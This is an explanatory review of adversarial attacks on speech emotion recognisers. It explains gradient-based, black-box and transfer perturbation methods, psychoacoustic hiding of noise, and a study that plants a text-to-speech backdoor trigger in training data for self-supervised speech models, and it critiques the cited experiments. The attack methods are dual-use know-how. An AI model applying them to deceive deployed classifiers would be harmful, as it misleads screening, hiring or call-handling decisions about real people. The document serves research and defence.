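# Adversarial Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition and Defences Against Adaptive Adversaries

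## What does a speech emotion recogniser do, and who would want to mislead it?

A speech emotion recognition (SER) system assigns an emotion label or score to a recording of speech. A typical system takes a few seconds of speech and returns one word from a short list, such as "angry", "happy", "sad" or "neutral". It uses pitch, tempo, loudness and other properties of the sound, and needs no transcript. *A systematic evaluation of adversarial attacks against speech emotion recognition models* (Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras, 2024) describes early uses of SER: an interactive film whose characters reacted to the viewer's voice, a call-centre tool that helped rank voice messages by the caller's mood, an aid for therapists looking for signs of depression and suicide risk, and a monitor of drivers' state of mind.

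Most current systems are neural networks. Someone who knows the network, or can probe it, can often compute a small change to the input that makes the network err. This change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. In speech, the perturbation is usually faint noise. A listener might still hear an angry caller in the altered recording while the recogniser returns "happy".

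### From a recording to a label

The system that Facchinetti and colleagues describe stores sound as a waveform, a row of 16,000 numbers per second that traces the movement of the microphone. If a caller talks for three seconds, the recording is 48,000 numbers long. The software trims silence from both ends, cuts longer recordings into three-second pieces and repeats shorter ones until they fill three seconds.

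Next the software turns the waveform into a log-Mel spectrogram, a picture of which frequencies are loud at which moments. It slides a 23-millisecond window over the waveform in steps of 11.5 milliseconds and measures the energy at each frequency in each window. It then pools these energies into 128 bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones because the Mel scale roughly follows human hearing. Finally, it takes the logarithm of each band's energy. Three seconds of speech become a grid of 128 by 261 numbers.

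The classifier works on that grid. Convolutional layers pick out local patterns, such as a rising pitch. A recurrent layer called a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer tracks how those patterns follow one another in time. The last layer produces one score per emotion and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The emotion with the highest probability becomes the label. An attacker therefore only has to change which emotion ranks highest, not make an angry voice look convincingly happy. If the system gives "sad" 0.45 and "neutral" 0.40, a small shift in those probabilities is enough to change the label to "neutral".

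Many newer systems replace the spectrogram with a self-supervised speech model. The best known are wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, large networks trained on unlabelled speech to predict something about hidden stretches of a recording. These models take the waveform directly and produce a long list of numbers for each small slice of time. SER developers add a small classifier on top and train the combination on recordings with emotion labels. Huang, Xie and Zhang (2026) build their recognisers this way in *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, using a two-layer classifier.

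An attacker who computes a change on the spectrogram still has to turn it into a sound before it can reach most real systems, because a phone line carries waveforms.

### The recordings and their disputed labels

Both kinds of system learn from collections of labelled speech, and research on attacks relies on a small number of these corpora.

| Corpus | Language | Speakers and material | Origin of the emotion |
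|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | English | Ten actors in pairs, scripted and improvised scenes | Acted |
| FAU-AIBO | German | Children giving orders to a robot dog | Spontaneous |
| EmoDB | German | Ten actors, ten sentences | Acted |
| EMOVO | Italian | Six actors, fourteen sentences | Acted |
| RAVDESS | English | 24 actors, most emotions at two strengths | Acted |
| DEMoS | Italian | 68 speakers | Induced by the experimenters |
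| TESS | English | Two actresses, 200 words in a fixed phrase | Acted |

In an acted corpus, the label is either the emotion the actor meant to convey or the one listeners heard, and the two do not always agree. Facchinetti and colleagues report that listeners who checked EMOVO recognised the intended emotion 80% of the time, even though the speakers were professional actors trying to be clear and were recorded with studio equipment. Spontaneous speech is even harder to label, because no intended emotion was specified in advance.

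Wong, Talat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unrequited Emotions* that labels given by outside listeners record how others perceive a speaker rather than what the speaker feels. IEMOCAP is unusual in holding both the annotators' judgments and the actors' own assessments. Researchers also disagree about what a label should be. Some use categories such as anger and fear, while others use scales such as valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how activated the speaker is). *Prohibited practices*, guidance on the European Union's AI Act from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, repeats a more basic worry from the Act's preamble, that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person does not express them consistently.

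Experimenters count an attack as successful when the system's answer differs from the corpus label, regardless of what the speaker felt. If listeners were split between "sad" and "neutral", switching the system's answer from one to the other is a weaker result than making it label clear fury as joy, but most summary figures count the two equally.

It also matters which emotion labels researchers keep. Facchinetti and colleagues wanted five reasonably balanced and distinct emotions per corpus, so they dropped some labels, including "angry" from all three corpora. Their opening example of a harmful attack is one that makes the system mistake a customer's irritation for joy, but they did not test the closest case, an attack on angry speech.

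### What the research is for, and what it uses

Wong and colleagues checked whether SER papers use data that suit their stated purposes. They drew a random sample from 959 papers in well-known speech and machine-learning venues, excluded those not mainly about SER, and coded the remaining 88 by hand for motivation, emotions and datasets. The most common motivation was to make voice assistants and other interactive systems respond better. Others included health care (almost always mental health), screening emergency or customer-service calls, education and entertainment.

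The papers' stated motivations had little to do with their choice of data. IEMOCAP appears in 41% of the papers, including at least one for each stated motivation. None of the six most popular corpora recorded people talking to a machine, though people express emotion more subtly to chatbots than to each other. Sixteen papers gave health care as a motivation, and eleven of those tested on speech that was almost entirely acted. Sixteen papers used only IEMOCAP, and just two of those mentioned entertainment, the field where acted speech would be a natural fit.

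Wong and colleagues argue that SER systems generalise poorly from one corpus to another, even between corpora collected in similar ways, so a good score on IEMOCAP is little guide to how a system will perform on a depressed patient's phone call. They acknowledge, though, that a shared benchmark lets researchers compare results. The counts are small, and a different sample would shift the percentages. Still, attack research has the same problem. EmoDB contains recordings of ten actors reading ten sentences in a soundproofed room, so an attack that halves a system's accuracy there could have a larger or smaller effect on a call centre's recordings.

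### Who might attack, and from where

The speaker is one possible attacker. A caller might want to be classified as angry by a call system that puts angry customers first, and a patient might want to hide low mood from a screening tool. Speakers may also add a perturbation to keep their emotions private. Attacking live speech is difficult because the speaker has to prepare the perturbation before speaking, and it must still work after passing through the microphone and phone-line compression.

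An attacker who handles the recording before it reaches the recogniser has an easier job. For example, if a client paid an outsourced call centre according to customer mood, the centre's staff would have each finished recording before the client's software scored it, and could compute a perturbation for that specific recording.

A person who submits files to a service, such as a job applicant who uploads a recorded interview, is in a third position. The applicant controls every number in the file. If the service returns its result, the applicant can alter the file, resubmit it and see what changes. Some attacks require only this kind of access.

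The harm a wrong label can do depends on how an organisation uses it. Facchinetti and colleagues imagine a screening tool that labels a depressed patient healthy, and a hiring tool that mistakes a candidate's anxiety for hostility. There is some evidence that firms would act on such output in hiring. Wong and colleagues cite an analysis of patent applications for emotion recognition at work, many of which treat the output as the truth about a person's inner state and as grounds for hiring, firing or calling the police.

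These attack scenarios are hypothetical. Facchinetti and colleagues cite no incident for any of theirs, and neither their paper nor that of Huang and colleagues documents an attack on an SER system in everyday use. Both groups ran their experiments on research corpora. The lack of documented attacks is weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack would be hard to notice. A company that receives the label "calm" seldom has anything to check it against.

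Since February 2025, the European Union has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions (European Commission, *AI Act*), except for medical or safety reasons (European Commission, *Scope and objectives*). The ban does not cover monitoring call-centre customers' emotions, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. However, emotion recognition outside the ban counts as high-risk, and the rules for that category apply from 2 December 2027 under the timetable in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

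### What the attacker knows, and how researchers keep score

In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's parameters and its gradients, which measure how each output responds to a small change in each input number. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's answers, or no access to the model at all. The applicant who uploads files normally has to use a black-box attack. The distinction can be less clear when a company builds on wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM, because anyone can download those models and so may have most of the target system without having seen it.

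Attackers also differ in whether they take the defence into account. Suppose a call centre passes every recording through a noise filter before classification. A fixed attack is chosen without regard to the filter, for instance a perturbation computed on the classifier alone. An adaptive adversary knows about the filter and designs a perturbation that still works after filtering. A defence can do well against a fixed attack and fail against an adaptive one, so its score means little unless we know which kind of attack it was tested against.

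Four measures recur in the experiments. Write f(x) for the label that the system gives to recording x, and y for the correct label.

- Accuracy is the share of recordings for which f(x) = y.
- Unweighted average recall (UAR) is the share of correct answers computed for each emotion separately, then averaged. If a test set holds 90 neutral recordings and 10 angry ones, a system that always answers "neutral" has an accuracy of 90% and a UAR of 50%.
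- Robust accuracy is the share of recordings that the system still classifies correctly under attack, so that f(x + δ) = y, where δ is the perturbation. The figure always belongs to a particular attack and to a budget, the largest perturbation that the attacker may use.
- Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. An untargeted attack needs any wrong label, and a targeted attack needs one chosen label.

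Attack success rates are hard to compare across papers because they are computed over different sets of recordings. Suppose a system has 80% accuracy, and an untargeted attack turns three quarters of its correct answers into wrong ones. The success rate is 75% over the recordings the system originally got right. If the 20% it already got wrong stay wrong, counting every wrong answer after the attack gives 80%. Robust accuracy is 20% either way, so it is safer for comparing papers.

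### Poisoning the training data

An adversarial perturbation changes a model's input but not the model itself. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data, so the developer unknowingly builds a faulty model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft taxonomy written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks partly by the stage of a system's life at which they occur. Inspecting the training set might expose poisoning, but it would not stop someone from perturbing a recording a year later.

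Huang and colleagues tested a form of poisoning called a backdoor. They generated a short clip with a text-to-speech program, mixed it into the later part of some training recordings and relabelled those recordings "angry". The trained model works almost normally on untouched speech but tends to classify a new recording as "angry" when it contains the clip. They tested four self-supervised models on corpora in Arabic, French, Mandarin and English. With 60% of the training recordings poisoned, the attack success rate ranged from 37.5% to 100%, depending on the model and the corpus. Accuracy on untouched speech, averaged over poisoning levels up to 60%, fell only from 87.0% to 84.6%. Huang and colleagues describe the necessary share of poisoned data as low, but this is hard to accept. An attacker who can relabel 60% of a training set already controls most of it, and on the English corpus even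 wav2vec 2.0, the most susceptible of the four models, needed about 40% before the success rate passed 80%. The success rate also counts recordings that were angry from the start, so in a balanced corpus of three emotions an accurate model would score about a third without any attack. They also call the clip imperceptible without reporting a listening test. The experiment does show that SER models can learn a planted association and keep most of their ordinary accuracy, but it tested no poisoned share below 10%, so it remains unclear whether an outsider who poisoned one recording in a hundred could achieve the same.

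## How can a tiny change to the sound change the predicted emotion?

An attacker who does not alter the training data has to mislead the network as its developer built it. The usual method uses the same mathematics as training.

To train a recogniser, software measures how wrong the network's answer is on a labelled recording. This measure is the loss, and the most common one is cross-entropy:

J(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

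Here, p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the network gives an angry recording a probability of 0.9 for "angry", the loss is about 0.1. If it gives only 0.1, the loss is 2.3. An algorithm called backpropagation computes how a small change in each of the network's parameters would affect the loss, and the software adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

The attacker keeps the network's parameters fixed and uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ(x, y). For a three-second waveform, this gradient is a list of 48,000 numbers, one per sample. If a number is positive, raising that sample slightly would increase the loss, and if it is negative, lowering the sample would. The attacker changes each sample in the direction that increases the loss, which makes the network's prediction worse.

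### One step along the gradient

The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The sign function turns each positive number into +1 and each negative number into −1, so every sample moves up or down by exactly ε. This discards the sizes of the gradient values, but they aren't needed if the only rule is that no sample may move by more than ε. Each sample can add something to the loss, so the attacker has no reason to move any of them by less. The attack takes one run of backpropagation.

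A toy recogniser shows why such small steps can matter. Suppose it multiplies each of a clip's 48,000 samples by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b, giving the score s(x) = w·x + b. It predicts "angry" if the score is positive and "calm" if it is negative. Samples lie between −1 and 1, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and one angry clip scores 0.3.

The attacker lowers each sample that has a positive weight by 0.001 and raises each sample that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, but all 48,000 changes together lower it by 0.48, from 0.3 to −0.18, and the label becomes "calm".

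Now suppose that each sample changes by the same 0.001, but in a random direction. Most of the contributions cancel out. The typical change in the score is 0.00001 × √48,000, or about 0.002, which is far too small to change the "angry" label. Random noise would have to be about 137 times as large before its typical effect reached 0.3. This is why a recogniser can cope well with background noise and still fail on a much quieter adversarial perturbation.

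With n samples and weights of average size m, the worst-case change moves the score by εmn and a random one moves it by about εm√n. *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications* (Gong and Poellabauer, 2017) calls this growth with n the accumulation effect and notes that 30 seconds of audio can contain more than a million samples. The argument assumes that the weights don't shrink as the clip gets longer. A network that averages its measurements over time gives each sample less weight in a longer clip, which removes some of the attacker's gain. The worst-case change still moves the score about √n times as far as random noise does, whatever the size of the weights.

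### How real networks differ from the toy

For the toy recogniser, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation that the limit allows. A real network has many non-linear layers, so the gradient accurately describes the network's behaviour only close to the original recording. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are still close enough to linear for the same reasoning to explain adversarial examples.

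Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested that assumption on image classifiers. They drew a line from each image to its FGSM version and computed where along the line the network behaves exactly linearly. If the assumption held strictly, the whole line would be one linear stretch, but it crossed many, typically more than a line in a random direction did. The gradients along the way differed from the starting gradient by more than 250% on average. So the linear account is too simple, at least for those networks, even though FGSM had changed the label of every image in the comparison. FGSM may work despite this because it uses only the signs of the gradient's components, which can stay the same while their sizes change a great deal. An attacker who relies on a single gradient can still miss better perturbations, because the gradient changes so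 much nearby.

Recurrent layers cause another problem, which Gong and Poellabauer found with emotional speech. They used six-second clips of 96,000 samples, and in a network with an LSTM layer, the gradient was close to zero for the first 60,000. The influence of an early sample passes through every later time step, and each step can shrink it, so little of it reaches the end. FGSM then has useful directions only for the last part of the clip. Gong and Poellabauer instead computed the perturbation on a second network, which had the same early layers but convolutional layers in place of the LSTM, and then applied it to the original. The attack worked on both networks, so the original's tiny gradients did not mean it was safe.

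### Taking many small steps

Since the gradient changes along the way, an attacker can take a small step, compute the gradient again and repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method (BIM):

x₀ = x, and xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. After each step, the Clip function brings any value that has moved more than ε from the original back within that limit. Kurakin and colleagues worked with images, whose pixel values run from 0 to 255, and changed each pixel by 1 per step. With ε set to 16, their rule for choosing the number of steps gave 20. They found that the iterative perturbations were finer than those of FGSM, which obscured the image with noise at large values of ε.

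They also described a targeted version. To make a recogniser predict "happy", the attacker computes the loss for the label "happy" and changes the audio in the direction that lowers it.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

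where Π, the projection, moves the result to the nearest point that the budget allows. If the budget is a maximum change per sample, Π does the same thing as BIM's clipping. The practical difference is that Mądry and colleagues start from a random point within the budget, and can run the attack again from other points and keep the best result. Restarts help because the loss has many separate peaks, and a climb from one starting point may end on a low one. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images, the peaks lay far apart but had similar heights. They took this as evidence that other attacks that use only gradients would seldom do much better than PGD. Their experiments were on small images, so the result may not carry over to speech.

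### Attacks that look for the smallest change

FGSM, BIM and PGD limit the size of the perturbation and try to maximise the model's loss within that limit. Three other common attacks minimise the perturbation needed to change the predicted label, and each measures size differently.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) minimises the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. It treats the boundaries between labels as flat, moves the input to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. The toy recogniser needs only one step, which changes every sample by 0.000625 and brings the score to exactly zero.

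The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is designed to change as few input values as possible. As Facchinetti and colleagues describe it, the attack computes how each output responds to each input value. It then picks the values that most raise the wrong label's score while lowering the original label's, changes them by a fixed amount and repeats. On the toy recogniser, it could reach the boundary by changing 30 of the 48,000 samples by 1.0 each, which would probably sound like clicks.

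Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises ‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ). The first term is the size of the perturbation δ added to the input x, and g is low when the network gives the wrong answer. A larger constant c puts more weight on fooling the network relative to keeping δ small. Different versions of the attack measure the size of δ by its Euclidean length, the number of changed values or the largest single change.

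The choice between these methods depends partly on computing time. When Facchinetti and colleagues ran DeepFool and the Euclidean version of Carlini and Wagner's attack on their emotion recognisers, Carlini and Wagner's attack took thousands of times as long but produced perturbations about a thousand times smaller. The difference in size is surprising because DeepFool is supposed to find the nearest boundary. It suggests that DeepFool's flat approximation was poor for these networks or that the settings did not suit them.

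### Measuring the budget

A maximum change per sample is the budget that FGSM uses: |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i. Speech researchers often use the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) instead, which compares the whole perturbation with the whole recording:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖)

The double bars stand for Euclidean length. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, turn this into a limit on the attacker. For an SNR of at least S decibels, the perturbation must satisfy

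‖δ‖ ≤ ‖x‖ · 10^(−S/20)

At 30 dB, their main setting, the factor is 10^(−1.5), or 0.032, so the perturbation's amplitude, averaged over the clip, can be at most about 3.2% of the speech's. Energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the perturbation has at most 0.1% of the speech's energy. They also tried budgets from 24 dB, which allows 6.3% of the amplitude, to 36 dB, which allows 1.6%.

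A per-sample budget ε can be converted to an SNR only if the level of the recording is known. In the toy example, each sample changes by 0.001. If the speech has an average (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.05, the SNR is 34 dB, but in a quieter recording with an average amplitude of 0.01, the same change gives 20 dB. Readers therefore need both ε and the recording level to judge how loud the perturbation is relative to the voice.

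### What a listener would notice

SNR doesn't measure whether people can hear the perturbation, because it averages over the whole clip and doesn't account for pitch. If an attacker with a 30 dB budget puts all of the perturbation into 30 milliseconds of a three-second recording, its amplitude there is almost a third of the speech's average. It would be an obvious burst of noise in a pause between words, but might go unnoticed under a loud vowel. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that SNR is "not a perceptual guarantee".

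Listening tests can show more directly whether people notice the perturbation, but the result depends on what the listeners are asked. Gong and Poellabauer played five attacked clips to each of ten listeners, with ε at 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The listeners named the right emotion every time and judged every clip to be natural speech. They also judged every clip with white noise at the same level to be natural. The perturbation therefore did not sound like tampering to them, but they may well have heard it as hiss.

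To hide the noise itself, attackers can use psychoacoustics, the study of how people perceive sound. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called frequency masking. MP3 compression uses the same limits of hearing to save space (*Imperio*, 2019). *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) computed hearing thresholds from the original recording and used them to limit where an attack could add sound.

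Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, built a similar attack on a system that transcribes speech. Their software cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and finds the strongest peaks in each window's spectrum. Each peak raises the level that another sound must reach at nearby frequencies before anyone can hear it. Adding these effects to the threshold of hearing in silence gives a masking threshold θ(k) for each frequency k. If p(k) is the level of the perturbation at that frequency, the attack pays a penalty equal to the average of

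max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

The penalty is zero when the perturbation stays below the threshold everywhere. Qin and colleagues first find a perturbation that fools the system while limiting how much each sample can change. They then drop that limit and minimise the penalty together with the system's loss for the target sentence, giving the penalty more weight when the attack succeeds and less when it fails. The final perturbation can have more energy than an unmasked one and still be harder to hear, because louder parts of the speech mask it.

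In a listening study, people reported noise in 19% of untouched clips, 23% of clips from the masked attack, and 66% of clips from an earlier attack that limited only how much each sample could change. The difference was easier to hear when clips were compared side by side. Listeners picked the untouched clip as the more natural one 66% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

The masked perturbations never worked once Qin and colleagues simulated the echoes of a room. They built other versions that worked about half the time despite the echoes, but listeners heard noise in 83% of those. These experiments attacked transcription, where the attacker must force an entire chosen sentence. Changing one emotion label is a smaller task and might need less noise, though the experiments did not test that.

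### Changing the waveform or the spectrogram

If a network takes a waveform directly, as wav2vec 2.0 does, the attacker perturbs the waveform. If a recogniser works on log-Mel spectrograms, the attacker can instead perturb the spectrogram, which is the grid of numbers that the classifier receives. Facchinetti and colleagues did this in all their attacks. This is convenient because attack software written for images can treat the grid as a picture.

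An edited spectrogram is hard to turn back into sound. In this system, neighbouring spectrogram windows overlap by half, so nearly every sample contributes to two columns of the grid. A change in the sound that alters one column will usually alter its neighbour too. If an attack edits a single cell without adjusting the neighbouring column to match, the edited grid may not correspond to any playable sound. The grid also leaves out information needed to reconstruct the waveform, such as the exact timing of each frequency's wave.

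Software can search for a waveform whose spectrogram comes close to the edited grid. But the recogniser will compute its own spectrogram from that waveform, and it will differ from the edited grid, perhaps by enough to undo the attack.

Gong and Poellabauer measured the damage from rebuilding alone by converting unattacked speech to mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) and back. MFCCs are an older and much coarser summary of the spectrum that reduces 20 to 40 milliseconds of sound to between 13 and 39 numbers. The conversion distorted the speech as much as a waveform perturbation with ε = 0.101, whereas their waveform attack reduced every classifier to guessing at ε = 0.08. Listeners judged only 6% of the rebuilt clips natural. A log-Mel grid with 128 bands keeps more detail, so rebuilding from it should lose less, but it still loses some.

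The size of a perturbation on a spectrogram is also a poor guide to its size as sound, because the spectrogram's values are logarithmic. If a cell is 80 dB below the loudest one, raising it by 20 dB changes the spectrogram a lot but adds only about a millionth of the loudest cell's energy. Raising the loudest cell by 1 dB changes the spectrogram much less but adds about a quarter of that cell's energy.

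Facchinetti and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy on the edited grids. When they turned such grids back into audio, a listener could usually pick out the attacked recordings because they were noticeably quieter. Their results are good evidence that the classifier is fragile, but they do not establish that a caller or a job applicant could exploit the weakness with a recording. To test that, an experimenter would have to turn each edited grid back into audio, run it through the complete system and count the errors again.

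Some attacks on features still work after the waveform is rebuilt. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (2022), Kreuk and colleagues perturbed acoustic features, rebuilt the waveform and cut the accuracy of a different kind of speech system from 81% to about 62%. Researchers cannot identify which attacks would survive this step by testing only on the spectrogram.

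Attackers can also avoid this problem by backpropagating through the spectrogram calculation to the waveform samples, even when the network only receives a spectrogram. Qin and colleagues perturbed the waveform to attack a transcription system that works on spectra. Mousavi and colleagues also compute gradients through all the processing steps before the classifier, and one of their tasks is emotion recognition. Such an attack produces a playable recording from the start. Saving it as an ordinary 16-bit file shifts each sample by at most about 0.000015, which is far less than the 0.001 perturbation in the toy example, so a perturbation as large as the one in that example would reach an upload service almost intact.

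## How often do attacks succeed, and how much must the attacker know?

An attacker who has the recogniser's parameters can compute gradients directly. One who can only upload files has to use the recogniser's outputs, develop the attack on a different network, or distort the voice without using any model. Experiments on emotion recognition cover all these cases, and the attacks often succeed. But the amount of noise allowed varied widely between experiments, and some of the highest success rates come from changes that a listener would probably notice.

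### Full access to the network

In 2017, Gong and Poellabauer ran what they believed was the first adversarial attack on systems that judge how people speak rather than what they say. They trained two networks, one convolutional and one with an LSTM layer, to tell sad speech from angry speech in 2,187 IEMOCAP recordings, keeping a fifth of the recordings for testing. The convolutional network misclassified 15% of unaltered test recordings, and the LSTM network 16%. They then applied FGSM twice with ε = 0.015, using the convolutional network's gradients, which raised that network's error rate to 42.5%. The same altered recordings raised the LSTM network's error rate to 48%, although the attack had not used its gradients.

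An attacker who knows the correct answer to a two-way choice can push the error rate above 50%, in principle to 100%. Gong and Poellabauer treat 50%, the error rate of guessing, as the maximum. Measured against 100%, the attack was weak, perhaps because it took only two steps.

It is also odd that the attack did more damage to the network it was not computed on. Part of the damage may have come from adding noise of any kind, rather than from this particular noise. That would fit the LSTM network's errors, which barely changed at small values of ε and then rose quickly. Testing both networks on white noise of the same strength could show whether this is right, but Gong and Poellabauer report white-noise results only from their human listeners.

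The perturbation budget was also large. The recordings were scaled to run from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.015 corresponds to 0.03 on the toy example's scale of −1 to 1, or 30 times the toy perturbation. If the speech had an average amplitude of 0.1 on the toy example's scale, the SNR would be only about 10 dB.

The convolutional network had similar error rates on unaltered speech when identifying the speaker's gender (12%) and emotion (15%). At ε = 0.02, the gender error rate rose to 25% and the emotion error rate to 46.5%. A network's accuracy on ordinary speech is therefore a poor guide to how easily an attacker can mislead it.

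Facchinetti and colleagues made the widest comparison of attacks. They trained their convolutional and LSTM design separately on German, Italian and English speech, with five emotions per language, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 20%. They then ran seven untargeted attacks on the log-Mel spectrograms.

| Attack | What it uses | German (EmoDB) | Italian (EMOVO) | English (RAVDESS) | Average change per cell |
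|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.9% | 87.2% | 91.1% | – |
| FGSM | Gradients | 10.9% | 7.0% | 14.6% | 0.20 to 1.07 |
| BIM | Gradients | 6.7% | 7.6% | 5.9% | 0.15 to 0.16 |
| DeepFool | Gradients | 6.1% | 8.6% | 5.2% | 1.1 to 1.9 |
| JSMA | Gradients | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 0.002 to 0.003 |
| Carlini and Wagner | Gradients | 6.9% | 8.5% | 6.0% | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| PixelAttack | Confidence scores | 54.7% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 0.0006 to 0.0009 |
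| BoundaryAttack | Labels only | 4.5% | 7.6% | 20.4% | 0.76 (German), 1.31 (English) |

The percentages are accuracies after the attack. Facchinetti and colleagues standardised the spectrograms before training, so a change of 1 is roughly one standard deviation of their values. They did not hold the attacks to the same limit on the size of the change. They tried several settings for each attack and reported the one that left the lowest accuracy, so the last column matters as much as the others. DeepFool and BIM leave similar accuracies, but DeepFool changes the average spectrogram cell about ten times as much.

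JSMA stands out because it makes the model misclassify almost every input while changing very little. In its best setting, each step changed a cell by 1, and the average change across all 33,408 cells was 0.002 to 0.003. If it changed each chosen cell only once, it altered roughly 70 to 100 cells. Such isolated edits may not survive conversion back to sound.

The network still classifies a few per cent of recordings correctly under nearly every attack, but this may be an artefact. If the attack software pushed each recording away from the network's predicted label rather than the true label, some of the network's original mistakes would become correct answers. Accuracy after BIM did not change with ε, which fits this explanation. The true vulnerability may therefore be even closer to total than the table suggests.

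### Do language and the speaker's sex matter?

Facchinetti and colleagues also compared three languages. Average accuracy under the five gradient-based attacks fell to between 6% and 7% in each. They first conclude that the languages are equally vulnerable, but later suggest that English is somewhat more vulnerable and Italian somewhat less. The experiment cannot support the second claim because it uses only one corpus per language, and the corpora also differ in their actors, their sentences and the five emotions the researchers kept.

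The evidence that attacks affect men's and women's speech differently is just as weak. The gradient-based attacks left lower accuracy on men's speech in 9 of 15 comparisons, but a fair coin would land heads at least 9 times in 15 about 30% of the time. Most of the gaps were below four percentage points. PixelAttack produced larger gaps. In English, it left accuracy at 41.9% on women's speech and 22.5% on men's, but in Italian, accuracy was lower on women's speech.

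The original accuracies may also be too high. Many SER researchers test on speakers who are absent from the training data. Because the corpora have different numbers of actors, Facchinetti and colleagues instead split the recordings at random, so the same voices appear in training and testing. They also made eight extra copies of each recording by changing its speed or pitch, apparently before they split the data. If so, the test set contains altered copies of training recordings.

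This might help explain why the network did better on EMOVO than the human listeners who checked the corpus, although the listeners had more emotions to choose from. The network would probably be less accurate on unfamiliar speakers even before an attack, leaving less accuracy for the attacks to remove. It is unclear whether each recording would then need a larger or smaller perturbation.

Networks like these, trained from scratch on a few hundred or a few thousand acted recordings, are no longer typical, so their exact accuracies are out of date. The comparison between attacks is still useful because it shows why a recogniser shouldn't be judged by FGSM alone. On RAVDESS, FGSM reduced accuracy to 14.6%, while BIM reduced it to 5.9% with a smaller average change to the input.

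### Only the network's answers

PixelAttack and BoundaryAttack use no gradients. PixelAttack needs the network's confidence in the correct label. It starts with many random candidates, each of which changes a few cells of the spectrogram. It then combines and varies the candidates, keeps those that lower the confidence most, and repeats. Changing at most ten of the 33,408 cells cut accuracy on RAVDESS from 91.1% to 32.2%.

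BoundaryAttack needs only the network's predicted label. It starts with an input so different from the original that the network already mislabels it. It then takes a random step that keeps the same distance from the original, followed by a small step towards the original, and keeps the result if the label is still wrong. After many repetitions, the input lies close to the boundary between the right label and a wrong one.

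Facchinetti and colleagues note that BoundaryAttack reduced accuracy more than most of the gradient-based attacks on the German and Italian corpora, and take this as a sign that an attacker can succeed with little information. The accuracy results support this, but BoundaryAttack starts from an input the model already misclassifies, so it should end with a misclassified input nearly every time. Its distance from the original is therefore more informative. BoundaryAttack changed the average cell almost five times as much as BIM in German and nine times as much in English, so the attacker with less information made larger perturbations.

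A job applicant who uploads recordings would also have to query the service at every step of the search, and the service could limit the number of uploads or detect hundreds of near-identical files. Both attacks submitted edited spectrograms, so the applicant would have to run the same search on the waveform, which has more values to change.

### Practising on a different network

An attacker can avoid all those uploads by computing the perturbation on another network and hoping it transfers to the target. Gong and Poellabauer's LSTM result is an example, but transfer was easy there because the two networks shared the design of their early layers and were trained on the same recordings.

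Ren, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Transferability of Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Lifelong Learning*, tried to build an attacker that works on several networks. The attacker is a neural network that takes a log-Mel spectrogram and produces a perturbation of the same dimensions in one pass. During training, a target recogniser classifies the altered spectrogram, and the attacker's loss combines two terms. One falls as the correct label's score drops relative to the other labels' scores, and the other falls as the altered spectrogram gets closer to the original.

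The training then moves on to a second target. Ordinary further training would let the attacker forget how to fool the first one, so Ren and colleagues add a penalty:

λ · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here, θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after the first target, and θᵢ is its current value. Fᵢ estimates how much that parameter mattered for fooling the first target. The attacker can change unimportant parameters freely, but changing important ones adds a large penalty. The constant λ sets the weight given to the first target.

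Ren and colleagues call this a black-box attack because the attacker does not know the target's parameters. However, the training appears to need gradients that pass through the target, which would make the attack white-box during training. If so, only the results on targets left out of the training are evidence that the attack transfers.

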